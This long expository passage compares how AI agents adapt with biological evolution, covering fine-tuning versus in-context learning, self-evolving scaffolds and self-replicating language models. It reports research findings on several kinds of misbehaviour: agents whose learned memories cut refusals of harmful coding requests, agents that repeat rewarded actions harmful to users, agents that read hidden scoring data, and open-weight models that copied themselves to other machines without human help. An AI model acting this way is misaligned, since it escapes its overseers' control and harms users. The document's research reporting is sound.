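An operator can pass information to later copies of a model by putting it in a prompt or training it into the weights, and the choice may affect what the copies can do with it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by testing Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts. In one test, the facts were about fictional celebrities and took the form "this person directed that film", but the question reversed the order, giving the film and asking for its director. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them.

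The advantage of context was smaller in other tests, where it was clear for deductions that combine two facts but minimal when the model had to work out everything about a category from a single statement. Still, an operator who fine-tuned an agent on the sentence "latency is now called duration" could not assume the agent would know what "duration" used to be called.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite advantage in a different task. They taught 18 open models an artificial language made of strings of symbols, then checked whether the models assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with one error. Given the same examples, most models learned better from fine-tuning than from context. When the team changed between one and five of the language's grammar rules, the two methods did about equally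 well, and both worked well only when a single rule had changed. Training the models' weights had therefore given them an advantage only on the original language.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could draw conclusions from facts, which is easier when the facts are in its context, whereas Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it could absorb a pattern from many examples, which suits training. The largest model in the Ghosh study had 13 billion parameters, and bigger ones may be better at learning from context. Ghosh and colleagues also note that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation during training, while examples in the context take computing time whenever the model uses them.

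Lampinen and colleagues combined the two. They had a model reason in context about the training facts, writing out reversals and other consequences, and added these texts to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did much better, and in many tests it beat the model that had the facts in its context. Conclusions that would have ended with a run became part of the weights. This resembles genetic assimilation, except that the model trained directly on what it had worked out, with no selection among variants.

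### Where the comparison with biology is weak

Saving a file can turn a plastic change into a heritable one. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then others to handle combat and predict moving patrols. A new copy inherits this adaptation if it starts with those files, but the adaptation ends with the game if the operator deletes them. An operator could also paste the whole record of a run into the next one, passing everything in the old context to the new copy. For an agent, unlike a water flea, whether a change is heritable depends on how someone has set up the storage, and the inheritance is Lamarckian because the new copy receives changes acquired during an earlier run.

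General reasoning may also work in conditions that no training covered, whereas selection had never shaped the water flea clone's response at 30 °C. A model may have learned widely useful procedures, such as trying an action, comparing the result with a prediction and revising its guess. The broadly trained models of Goddard and colleagues are a small but clear example, because the team knew exactly which rules it had left out. The ARC-AGI-3 results are more impressive but harder to interpret, because developers could have trained their models on the public games or similar ones. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

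Copies can also share a fix without descending from the agent that found it. *Organismal Agency and Rapid Adaptation* (Le, 2026) similarly distinguishes what passes down a lineage in living things from learned behaviour that spreads between peers. If a thousand running agents use one tool collection, a parser that one of them saves is immediately available to all of them, including those that started earlier. Generation time does not limit this spread, and it requires no selection among agents, although some systems do select among scaffolds and others copy and mutate weights. A shared mistake spreads just as fast. If the parser misreads the new field, every agent that uses it produces the same wrong report. Agents working out the change separately might have made different mistakes, which someone comparing their reports could have noticed.

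## Agents that rewrite the prompts and code their successors use

An agent that saves a parser passes it on without any selection among alternative parsers. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that do select among scaffolds, and most follow the same loop. An agent, or a second model that has read the records of its runs, proposes a change to the prompt, tools or code. The system applies the change to a copy, scores the copy on a set of tasks, and uses the better copies as parents of later ones. The base weights stay fixed, so any lasting improvement has to come from changes to the scaffold.

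The loop resembles natural selection, except that most changes are proposed in response to failures in the parent's own runs rather than at random. This makes the inheritance partly Lamarckian.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real agent, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on programming tasks instead. It started from a single coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

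Each of its 80 rounds starts with the choice of a parent. A second model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The child attempts ten tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code. About half of the children in one run failed this test. The rest join an archive that keeps every working agent, and each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

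1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. Like the dormant eggs in the mud of Felbrigg Hall Lake, an old variant in the archive can found a new line long after others have overtaken it. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

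On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version without the archive, which always modified its latest working agent, reached only 23% on SWE-bench. A version in which the original agent made all the changes reached 39%, so the improved agents were probably also better at improving their successors.

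The best agents could edit a single passage instead of a whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. This second feature is heritable, but it works by letting an agent adapt more during each run.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *HarnessX* (2026) reports gains in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, averaging 14.5 percentage points. However, its "evolved" score is the highest from any round, so luck probably inflates it somewhat.

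### DarwinX and noisy scores

A model's output varies by chance, so a variant can be selected because of one lucky score. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites differences of 2.2 to 6 points between repeated runs of the same agent on SWE-bench, often as large as the effect of one accepted change.

The breeders' rule shows how much chance in the scores matters. Suppose variants attempt 30 tasks and solve each about half the time, and their true abilities differ with a standard deviation of one task. Chance adds a variance of 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 to the score from a single run, so the equivalent of heritability is 1 / (1 + 7.5), or 0.12. A variant that scores five tasks above the average is then, on average, only 0.6 tasks better in true ability. Averaging five runs cuts the chance variance to 1.5 and raises the heritability to 0.4, so the same lead implies a real advantage of two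 tasks.

DarwinX tests child agents in stages. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it first runs each child three times per task on a changing subset. The child passes if its overall solve rate rises and its losses on individual tasks stay within a set limit. Before the child can influence the search, DarwinX reruns tasks that the child's ancestors solved, and it confirms candidates with five runs per task on the full set. It also keeps the losing variants and tries to merge those that solve different tasks.

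Zhang, Dai and colleagues applied this to Monet, an agent made by the software company Salesforce.

| Benchmark | Tasks used for selection | Comparison scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The same 89 tasks | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld | 94 other TerminalWorld tasks | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity (browser tasks) | 300 invented tasks | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench tasks | 80.8% | 84.2% |

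In the browser test, the evolved scaffold beat a standard browser scaffold with the same model, GPT-5.5, by about seven points. The standard scaffold solved 86.1%. The browser result looks the most impressive because Monet was originally a coding agent and started far behind.

Results on TerminalWorld show that selection can overfit the tasks used for screening. The agent's score on those tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%, but on 41 unseen tasks the number solved rose only from 25 to 28, a difference that chance could easily produce. An earlier scaffold that had not evolved on TerminalWorld also solved 28 of the unseen tasks.

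### A market that selects prompts

In both systems, the model that proposes changes has information about what the agents are for and where they failed. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, withheld that information. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, they all received the same arithmetic problem, which required two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction.

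Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the system replaced it with a descendant of one of the five most profitable survivors.

Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's system prompt "with variation", and the descendant inherited the rewritten version. The rewriting instruction did not mention the market or its payments. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and did not know they could go bankrupt, so none of them could plan for the market.

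As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which the system removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen parents. Any trend in this condition would come from the rewriting or from chance, not from selection. They ran each condition ten times, with the same ten sets of sums.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left (of 20) |
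|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nothing there penalised correct answers. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more also got more sums right (a correlation of 0.82). The link was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it is a property of the model. Biologists call such traits correlated, and selection on one also changes the other. Surviving prompts late in the token market included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

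Writing out the steps of a sum is a form of in-context adaptation, and the token market charged agents each time they did it. This charge resembles the induced cost of plasticity in Chevin and colleagues' model. Selection removed the expensive behaviour even though the agents could no longer do their job without it.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, although the rise was not statistically significant. Selection may therefore explain only part of the gain under fines. Compared with the neutral populations, fines added 27 points of accuracy rather than 57, and their effect on token use could be due to chance. Both declines in the token market were clearly larger than any decline in the neutral runs.

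Only the population with fines ended up earning enough to support itself. An agent there had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit, and the average agent went from losing 215 units a round to gaining 70. In the token market, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. Neither population could die out, because the system refilled every vacancy, so the experiment shows adaptation but not evolutionary rescue.

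By the end, most token-market populations had narrowed to the descendants of a single founder. Pilgrim and colleagues did not move any population from one market to the other, so it is unknown whether token-market populations could recover their accuracy under fines. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task. An agent that is wrong nine times out of ten would presumably not stay in business where customers check the answers.

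### New tasks

An evolved scaffold may suit only the tasks used to select it, much as the zebrafish bred for heat tolerance lost part of their advantage in warm water. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for evolving a scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for testing it. Across three models, the average score on the test tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved scaffold. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that earlier studies also found that gains shrink markedly or vanish on new tasks.

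An evolved scaffold can score below the original on benchmarks it wasn't evolved on. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-Harness, a system that searches for better scaffold code. Its scaffold gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for evolution but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, a different programming benchmark. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness also fell below the original scaffold when moved between two other coding benchmarks, in both directions. That paper's own system stores general changes separately from benchmark-specific ones. When only the general changes were moved to the new benchmark, scores rose by 14 points in one direction and 23 in the other.

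Xia and colleagues tried another remedy, which amounts to inheriting a response to a cue. Each inherited rule in their system has a trigger, such as the agent being about to finish, and guidance on what to check against the current task. These rules raised the score on DeepSWE from 73.2%, without inherited rules, to 76.4%. The score was 72.6% when the agent received the same guidance at the first opportunity instead of at the trigger, and 65.5% when the rule kept its trigger but prescribed a particular correction that had worked on the old tasks.

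That comparison supports inheriting ways of adjusting rather than ready-made solutions, at least when tasks vary. The gain over the original scaffold is less certain, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.8.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements transferred better. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%, but the one evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%. The original agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, and fixing such a basic defect should help with almost any programming task.

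An inherited addition can also weaken older skills. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) reports that performance on earlier tasks fell by up to 5.3% when the scaffold gained more tools, and by up to 34.7% when it gained more agents to delegate to. The model's weights stayed the same, but it had more options and therefore more chances to choose badly.

### New models

An agent's scaffold, the prompts and code around its model, can still be used after the model it evolved with is replaced, whereas no organism keeps its genes and gets a new brain. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their best agents with other models.

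| Benchmark | Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results provide little support. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the score of o3-mini, the model used during its evolution, by 16.5 points, but raised the score of each Claude model by little more than one point.

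Later tests also found positive but modest transfer. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), evolved tools added 2.0 points for a model trained without them and 4.8 points for one trained alongside them. The weights and the scaffold had adapted to each other, so replacing either loses part of the benefit.

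When the DarwinX scaffold moved from Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench, its model also changed, from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The 80.8% in the table comes from a different, already strong scaffold, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the original gain survived. Zhang, Dai and colleagues say they have not measured how much of a scaffold survives a change of model, or how many generations of selection would restore the rest. Their archive might speed up the recovery if an old variant suits the new model, but that is also untested.

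### What a capable model gains

Xia and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a new scaffold. If the old one solves a share p of the tasks, and the new one recovers a share r of the failures but spoils a share q of the successes, then

net gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

Suppose a new scaffold recovers 40% of failures and spoils 10% of successes, whichever model uses it.

| Solved with the old scaffold | Recovered | Spoiled | Net gain |
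|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 points | 2 points | +30 |
| 50% | 20 points | 5 points | +15 |
| 80% | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |
| 90% | 4 points | 9 points | −5 |

A change that greatly improves a weak agent can make a strong one worse. Measured gains are mostly larger for weaker agents. In HarnessX, the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, consistently gained the most, including 44 points on a benchmark of household tasks.

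However, very weak models may be unable to use what they inherit. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, compared six models with evolving scaffolds. On SWE-bench, the mid-level Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 and the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4. Qwen3-32B loaded the inherited instructions in about a quarter of cases, compared with 96% for strong models, and often stopped following them partway through a task. It made little difference which model wrote the instructions.

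Strong models may show small gains because they already solve most tasks and have little room to improve. Alternatively, they may work out during the run what a better scaffold would have provided. This in-context adaptation would then hide the difference between scaffolds, as learning reduced the advantage of better genes to a quarter of its size in an earlier example.

To separate the two, researchers would have to vary how much a model can adapt within a run while keeping its weights and tasks the same. None of these studies of evolved scaffolds did so. ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra come closest, although they are for two given scaffolds, not ones produced by selection. The fuller scaffold led by about 80 points at low reasoning effort, but by only about 37 when each scaffold's best score is compared, so more reasoning within the run made up for part of what the other scaffold lacked.

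Wang and colleagues found that repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold could also do at least as well as evolving the scaffold. They gave each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench, with no access to the correct results. Evolving the scaffold produced an average score of 67.4%, slightly below the original's 68.2%. Making five attempts with the original and letting the model pick the best produced 72.3%.

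The result reversed in long, unfamiliar games. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% when it could only refine its play and 77.5% when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools. The games left more room for improvement and gave detailed feedback. But the model used each set of changes only in the game where it made them, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a new copy could use them in a different game.

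### When safe behaviour drifts

Selection on task scores can also change behaviour that the scores don't measure, as it did in the token market. Memory can have a similar effect even when no variants compete. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through SWE-bench for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

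The weights had not changed, so a fresh copy with the same memory would presumably inherit the lower refusal rate. The comparison does not show whether the strategies caused the drop or other text of the same length would have had a similar effect.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from past success. A customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings may start to offer refunds that nobody asked for. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such an agent stores well-rated runs and retrieves them when a later request looks similar. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases of this kind, set in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 chose the action that had earned good feedback before, even though it now harmed the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves,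 this figure does not measure how often such memories arise in ordinary use.

Tools carry a similar risk. In the same study, agents created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

Drift can also make an agent safer. Zhang, Dai and colleagues checked how Monet reached its results in the browser tasks and counted violations, such as reading hidden scoring data or directly altering an application's stored records. The number of runs with violations fell from 293 to 17 over 1,260 tasks as the scaffold evolved. The evolved prompts included instructions to work through the application's own functions and confirm that each change had been saved. Built-in blocks on some shortcuts may also have contributed.

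Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their self-modifying agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits. They warn that repeated self-modification could amplify faults over generations if the benchmark does not measure safety. Zhang, Dai and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, adding safety tests to the tasks that DarwinX reruns before a child can influence the search. A child that had lost a safe behaviour could then not pass the loss on.

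## Language models that copy themselves: which changes can be inherited

An exact copy of a model's weight file reproduces the model but adds no variation. Suppose a thousand such copies attempt a new task at which each has a 30% chance of success. About 300 succeed, but only by luck, so copying those 300 produces a generation that again succeeds 30% of the time. The h² in the breeders' rule is therefore zero, and selection has no effect however severe it is. Similarly, the dormant bacteria that survived ampicillin had no heritable advantage over those that died.

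A lineage of exact copies can respond to new conditions only with the plasticity it already has, unless someone changes the prompt or scaffold that the copies also inherit. Some current models can make such copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves to another computer without human help, and their copies did the same.

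Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether a model could reproduce in a way that does supply heritable variation, and compared five possibilities.

| Way of reproducing | What the copy inherits | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | None | Cannot evolve |
| Retraining from an inherited text | The text | Errors in copying the text | Evolves |
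| Copying and mutating the weights | The changed weights | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stalls or stops mutating |
| Training a new model on the parent's output | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in copying the text | Keeps the text, loses much of the knowledge |
| Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | Untested |

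### Retraining from an inherited text

In the second row, a generation passes on a text but no weights. The text contains the instructions for building and training the next model, which also learns to write the text out. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed this dual use of instructions for self-reproducing machines. Because the model's output varies by chance, it sometimes makes a mistake in copying the text, and the next generation inherits the mistake as a mutation. The weights correspond to a body that each generation develops anew.

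At first, 43 of 60 offspring over three generations were exact copies, and the mutations in the other 17 were all fatal because the text was nearly all program code. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. One surviving mutant had a changed word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them, so the variation was heritable.

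To find out whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Each model had the same amount of computing to use, first for its own training and then for its offspring. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, one that made the model slightly larger and one that made it learn faster.

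The population was small before it improved. The first model could make 24 offspring, each with a 5.5% chance of being an exact copy, so it left only 1.3 exact copies on average. In generations 1 to 3, at most 12 of the 100 places held a working model. The recovery resembles evolutionary rescue, except that no environmental change had caused the low numbers. This was also a single population, so nobody knows how often others would have died out before useful mutations appeared.

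An earlier population did die out. In that run, selection favored models that used fewer resources to reproduce, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model used very few, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Scheiner and colleagues found a slower form of evolutionary suicide in their simulations of costly plasticity.

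These models, which had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, also depended on an environment to run their programs, train their offspring and collect their output. Hintze compares this to the way a virus depends on its host cell. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first text, so the experiment shows that such a lineage can evolve, but not that one could arise or survive without help.

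The detailed results come from one research group, though an older system supports the general finding. In Shvartzman and Ram (2024), *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, 1,000 small networks copied their own 100-bit genotypes with occasional errors and learned new weights in each generation. The better a network recognised handwritten digits, the more offspring it left. Over 6,000 generations, the networks adapted and their mutation rate evolved. Shvartzman and Ram designed the genetic code so that small errors usually did little harm, which avoids much of the trouble Hintze's models had with fatal mutations.

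### What selection ignores

Hintze also followed single lineages for longer, continuing with the better offspring at each step. In one, the inherited text included a table of responses for a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The player has a blind spot and must remember what it has seen. The lineage began with 47.5% of its responses correct. Within 8 steps it beat 77.5%, the best possible score without memory, and after 107 steps it played perfectly.

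The self-copying language model improved about as fast as an ordinary search program that mutated the table directly. That speed depended on where the mutations fell. Hintze trained the model so that each offspring's table differed from its parent's in about 4 of 64 entries, while most of the remaining text stayed intact. Similarly, in some disease-causing bacteria, a few stretches of DNA mutate much more often than the rest.

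Content that was not under selection drifted, as chance errors accumulated and nothing removed them. A second lineage carried a short story that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. Selection probably contributed to the shortening, because a shorter text took fewer resources to copy. A third lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed, and the model could answer 84 of the questions.

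Even the lineage that learned the game became less efficient. An early mutation doubled the computation each copy required, and the lineage kept it because only the game score counted. One lineage of each kind is too few to estimate how quickly such losses build up.

### When the weights mutate

Retraining takes a lot of computing power, and a lineage could avoid it by copying its weights and changing a few at random. Hintze tested this with 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Each population had 100 models of about 11,000 weights each, and the models that played the block game best left the most offspring.

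The first model handled 50% of the blocks correctly. By the end, working models averaged only 57–60%, depending on the mutation rate, and the best population reached 77%. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out and another 12 stopped mutating.

The extinctions were a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations build up faster than selection can remove them. Biologists know the process from small asexual populations. Here the same weights stored both the responses for the game and the program that made the copies, and the program was much longer. Most mutations that had any effect therefore damaged the program. The game stayed the same throughout, so changing conditions did not cause the extinctions.

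In the 12 populations that stopped mutating, nearly all working models had acquired the same tiny change, which switched off the step that altered the weights. The change arose independently in each population. Models with it copied themselves exactly, so they passed on no new changes.

A rough calculation shows why such a change spreads. Suppose mutations ruin a tenth of a lineage's offspring, while a lineage that never mutates loses none. The ratio of non-mutating to mutating models then grows by 11% per generation, so non-mutating models go from 1% of the population to half in about 44 generations. In Hintze's experiment, each additional block handled correctly gave a model 20% more offspring on average. To keep up, the mutating lineage would need to handle one more block correctly about every 1.7 generations. The populations in the experiment gained only six to eight blocks out of 80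 over its whole course.

When Hintze prevented every model identical to its parent from reproducing, all 80 populations in the test died out.

### Why selection removes mutation

The same pressure appeared much earlier in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and compete. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found that a rate of roughly 4.6 mutations per genome per generation produced the most adaptation over about 15,000 generations. When they then let the rate evolve, it ended up far lower, even in populations that had started above the best rate and had to pass through it.

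Programs that never mutated won all 50 direct contests against programs with the best long-term mutation rate, each in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations reduce a lineage's numbers immediately, while the rare useful ones may come after the lineage has already lost.

How close the mutation rate evolves to its best value depends on how easily a population can reach better genotypes. In a simpler version of their experiment, Clune and colleagues alternated conditions between two seasons that favoured different genotypes. The mutation rate evolved to nearly its best value if each small step towards the favoured genotype helped, or if only a short stretch of harmful steps lay in between. If the harmful stretch was longer, the rate collapsed. Conditions also varied in the more complex version, and the rate still fell too low, so a changing environment was not enough to maintain mutation.

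Living things cannot stop mutating entirely. Hintze explains that more accurate copying takes more resources, and that once mutations are rare enough, selection for even fewer mutations is weaker than chance. Software has no such lower limit, because a computer can copy a file exactly using almost no resources. A lineage that stops mutating does well while conditions stay the same, but when they change, it has only plasticity to rely on.

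Larger models may survive random changes to their weights much better than smaller ones. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the greater the share of changes that improved its score on a given task, and on some tasks most changes helped. Changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, successfully fine-tuned models with billions of weights using an algorithm that varies and selects weights.

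In both studies an outside program made the copies, so no mutation could damage the copying itself. The meltdowns are therefore evidence about tiny models that also store their own copying program in their weights, but little evidence about whether a large model could improve through mutation if something else did the copying.

### A real model trained by its parent

For a test closer to current practice, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion weights. The child had the same design as its parent but started from random weights. Hintze trained it on text the parent generated and on the probabilities the parent assigned to each possible next token, and also trained it to write out the inherited text.

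| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Score above guessing, averaged over seven benchmarks | 100% (by definition) | 36% |
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming exercises passed | 81% | 39% |
| Medium programming exercises passed | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming exercises passed | 34% | 0% |

These results are for the largest training set, 2 billion tokens. Generating the text and training the child model took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, which cost $100–200, or three days on a consumer graphics card.

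The child lost the parent's weakest knowledge first. It correctly answered half of the questions on which the parent had been most confident, but only a quarter of the others. On science questions that came with a helpful paragraph, it kept 78% of the parent's advantage over guessing. On a harder science test, where the parent had scored only 14 points better than guessing, it kept none of that advantage. The inherited text survived much better because the child was trained on it directly, and 11 of 16 final test copies were exact.

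Some of the loss was due to the small training budget. The parent had trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than ten thousand times as many as the child. Hintze projects that with 100 billion tokens the child would answer 76 of the factual questions, almost as many as its parent. The projected benchmark score levels off at 41% of the parent's advantage, but a straight line that keeps rising fits the data just as well. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss a child trained on more tokens would recover.

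Evolution would require many children, which would take much more computation. Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The measurements cover only one generation, and later generations would probably lose more.

### How knowledge disappears over generations

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the loss with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die that matches those ten rolls. The new die can never show a 2, and neither can any die made from its rolls. Ten rolls of a fair die include no 2 about 16% of the time.

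Rare knowledge is the most likely to be lost. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 sentences that a model writes, a sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not including it. For a fact ten times as common, the chance is less than one in 20,000. Genes disappear from small populations in the same way, as the correct genes sometimes did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare words in simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first generation learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one learned from its predecessor's output. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% of the original rare words. That share rose to 49% when 10% of each generation's text came from the book, and to 75% when 30% did. A calculation that treated the words like genes in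 a finite population predicted these results closely, with no values adjusted to fit them.

If the world changes, even a perfect copy goes out of date. Le combines the two problems in one formula. Let φ be the share of facts that a generation learns from new, accurate text, σ the share of the rest that copying preserves, and u the share of facts that change between generations. Then

share known next time = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × share known now

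With φ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, a lineage in an unchanging world settles at 56% of the facts. If a fifth of the facts change each generation, it settles at 41%. Without new text, φ is zero and the lineage eventually loses all the facts.

### Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy

In the remaining route, a model would copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on a set of texts. Copying a file is enough to preserve the parent's knowledge, so the copy would not have to relearn everything. Later generations would also inherit the texts, with changes, which would give the lineage a source of variation.

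Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" because the child would start with what its parent had acquired through training. In the retrained lineages, each model passed on only the text, not its weights. The label fits the weights better than the texts. Ordinary natural selection would act on the texts too if they changed at random and the more successful lineages left more copies. Hintze lists systems that do parts of this, such as models that write their own fine-tuning data, but knows of none that inherits, varies and selects the training texts.

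Le tested the inheritance of fine-tuned weights without selection. A model with 125 million weights learned where 2,000 invented people lived, and some of the people moved between generations. In each of ten generations, 30% of the training text gave the current cities, and the previous generation's model generated the rest. Some lineages fine-tuned the previous generation's weights, while others fine-tuned the original weights each time. For comparison, Le also trained lineages only on text that gave the current cities.

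| People who move per generation | Correct, original weights each time | Correct, inherited weights | Outdated answers, inherited weights | Correct, current text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 40% | 12% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Inheriting weights worked better than resetting them to the original ones at every rate of change. In the unchanging world, it also worked better than training on current text alone, because each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. As people moved more often, more of the inherited knowledge became wrong.

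However, repeatedly fine-tuning inherited weights gradually removed some of the knowledge in the original weights. When Le trained similar lineages on summaries of research papers, those with inherited weights became worse at predicting rare words than those that returned to the original weights, and they were still getting worse after ten generations.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how much of the training text was current. When 40% of the people moved in each generation, lineages with inherited weights got 9% of the current cities right if a tenth of their training text was up to date, and 46% if half of it was.

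## How much faster inherited learning adapts than selection

Inheriting trained weights helped Le's lineages keep up with changing facts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much time this kind of inheritance saves after a single lasting change. It compares three populations: one that adapts by natural selection alone, one whose members also pass on what they learn, and one whose members also search for better behaviour before passing it on.

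### The growth a badly adapted lineage loses

Suppose a bird can nest early or late. Early nests succeed only in warm springs and late nests only in cold ones, and each successful bird leaves two offspring. The model ignores mating and treats the birds as clones. If a share f of the lineage nests early, its numbers change by a factor of 2f in a warm spring and 2(1 − f) in a cold one. A lineage that always nested early would do best in warm springs, but the first cold one would wipe it out. Lo and Zhao show that the best share in the long run is p, the probability of a warm spring.

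With any other share, a lineage loses growth in each generation:

growth lost = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Close to the optimum, doubling the distance from it roughly quadruples the loss, as in the earlier models of lag.

Now suppose that warm springs become more common, rising from 20% to 80% of all springs. The lineage still has f = 0.2, but the best share is 0.8. Lo and Zhao represent inherited learning with the rule

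f(t + 1) = f(t) + λ × (p − f(t))

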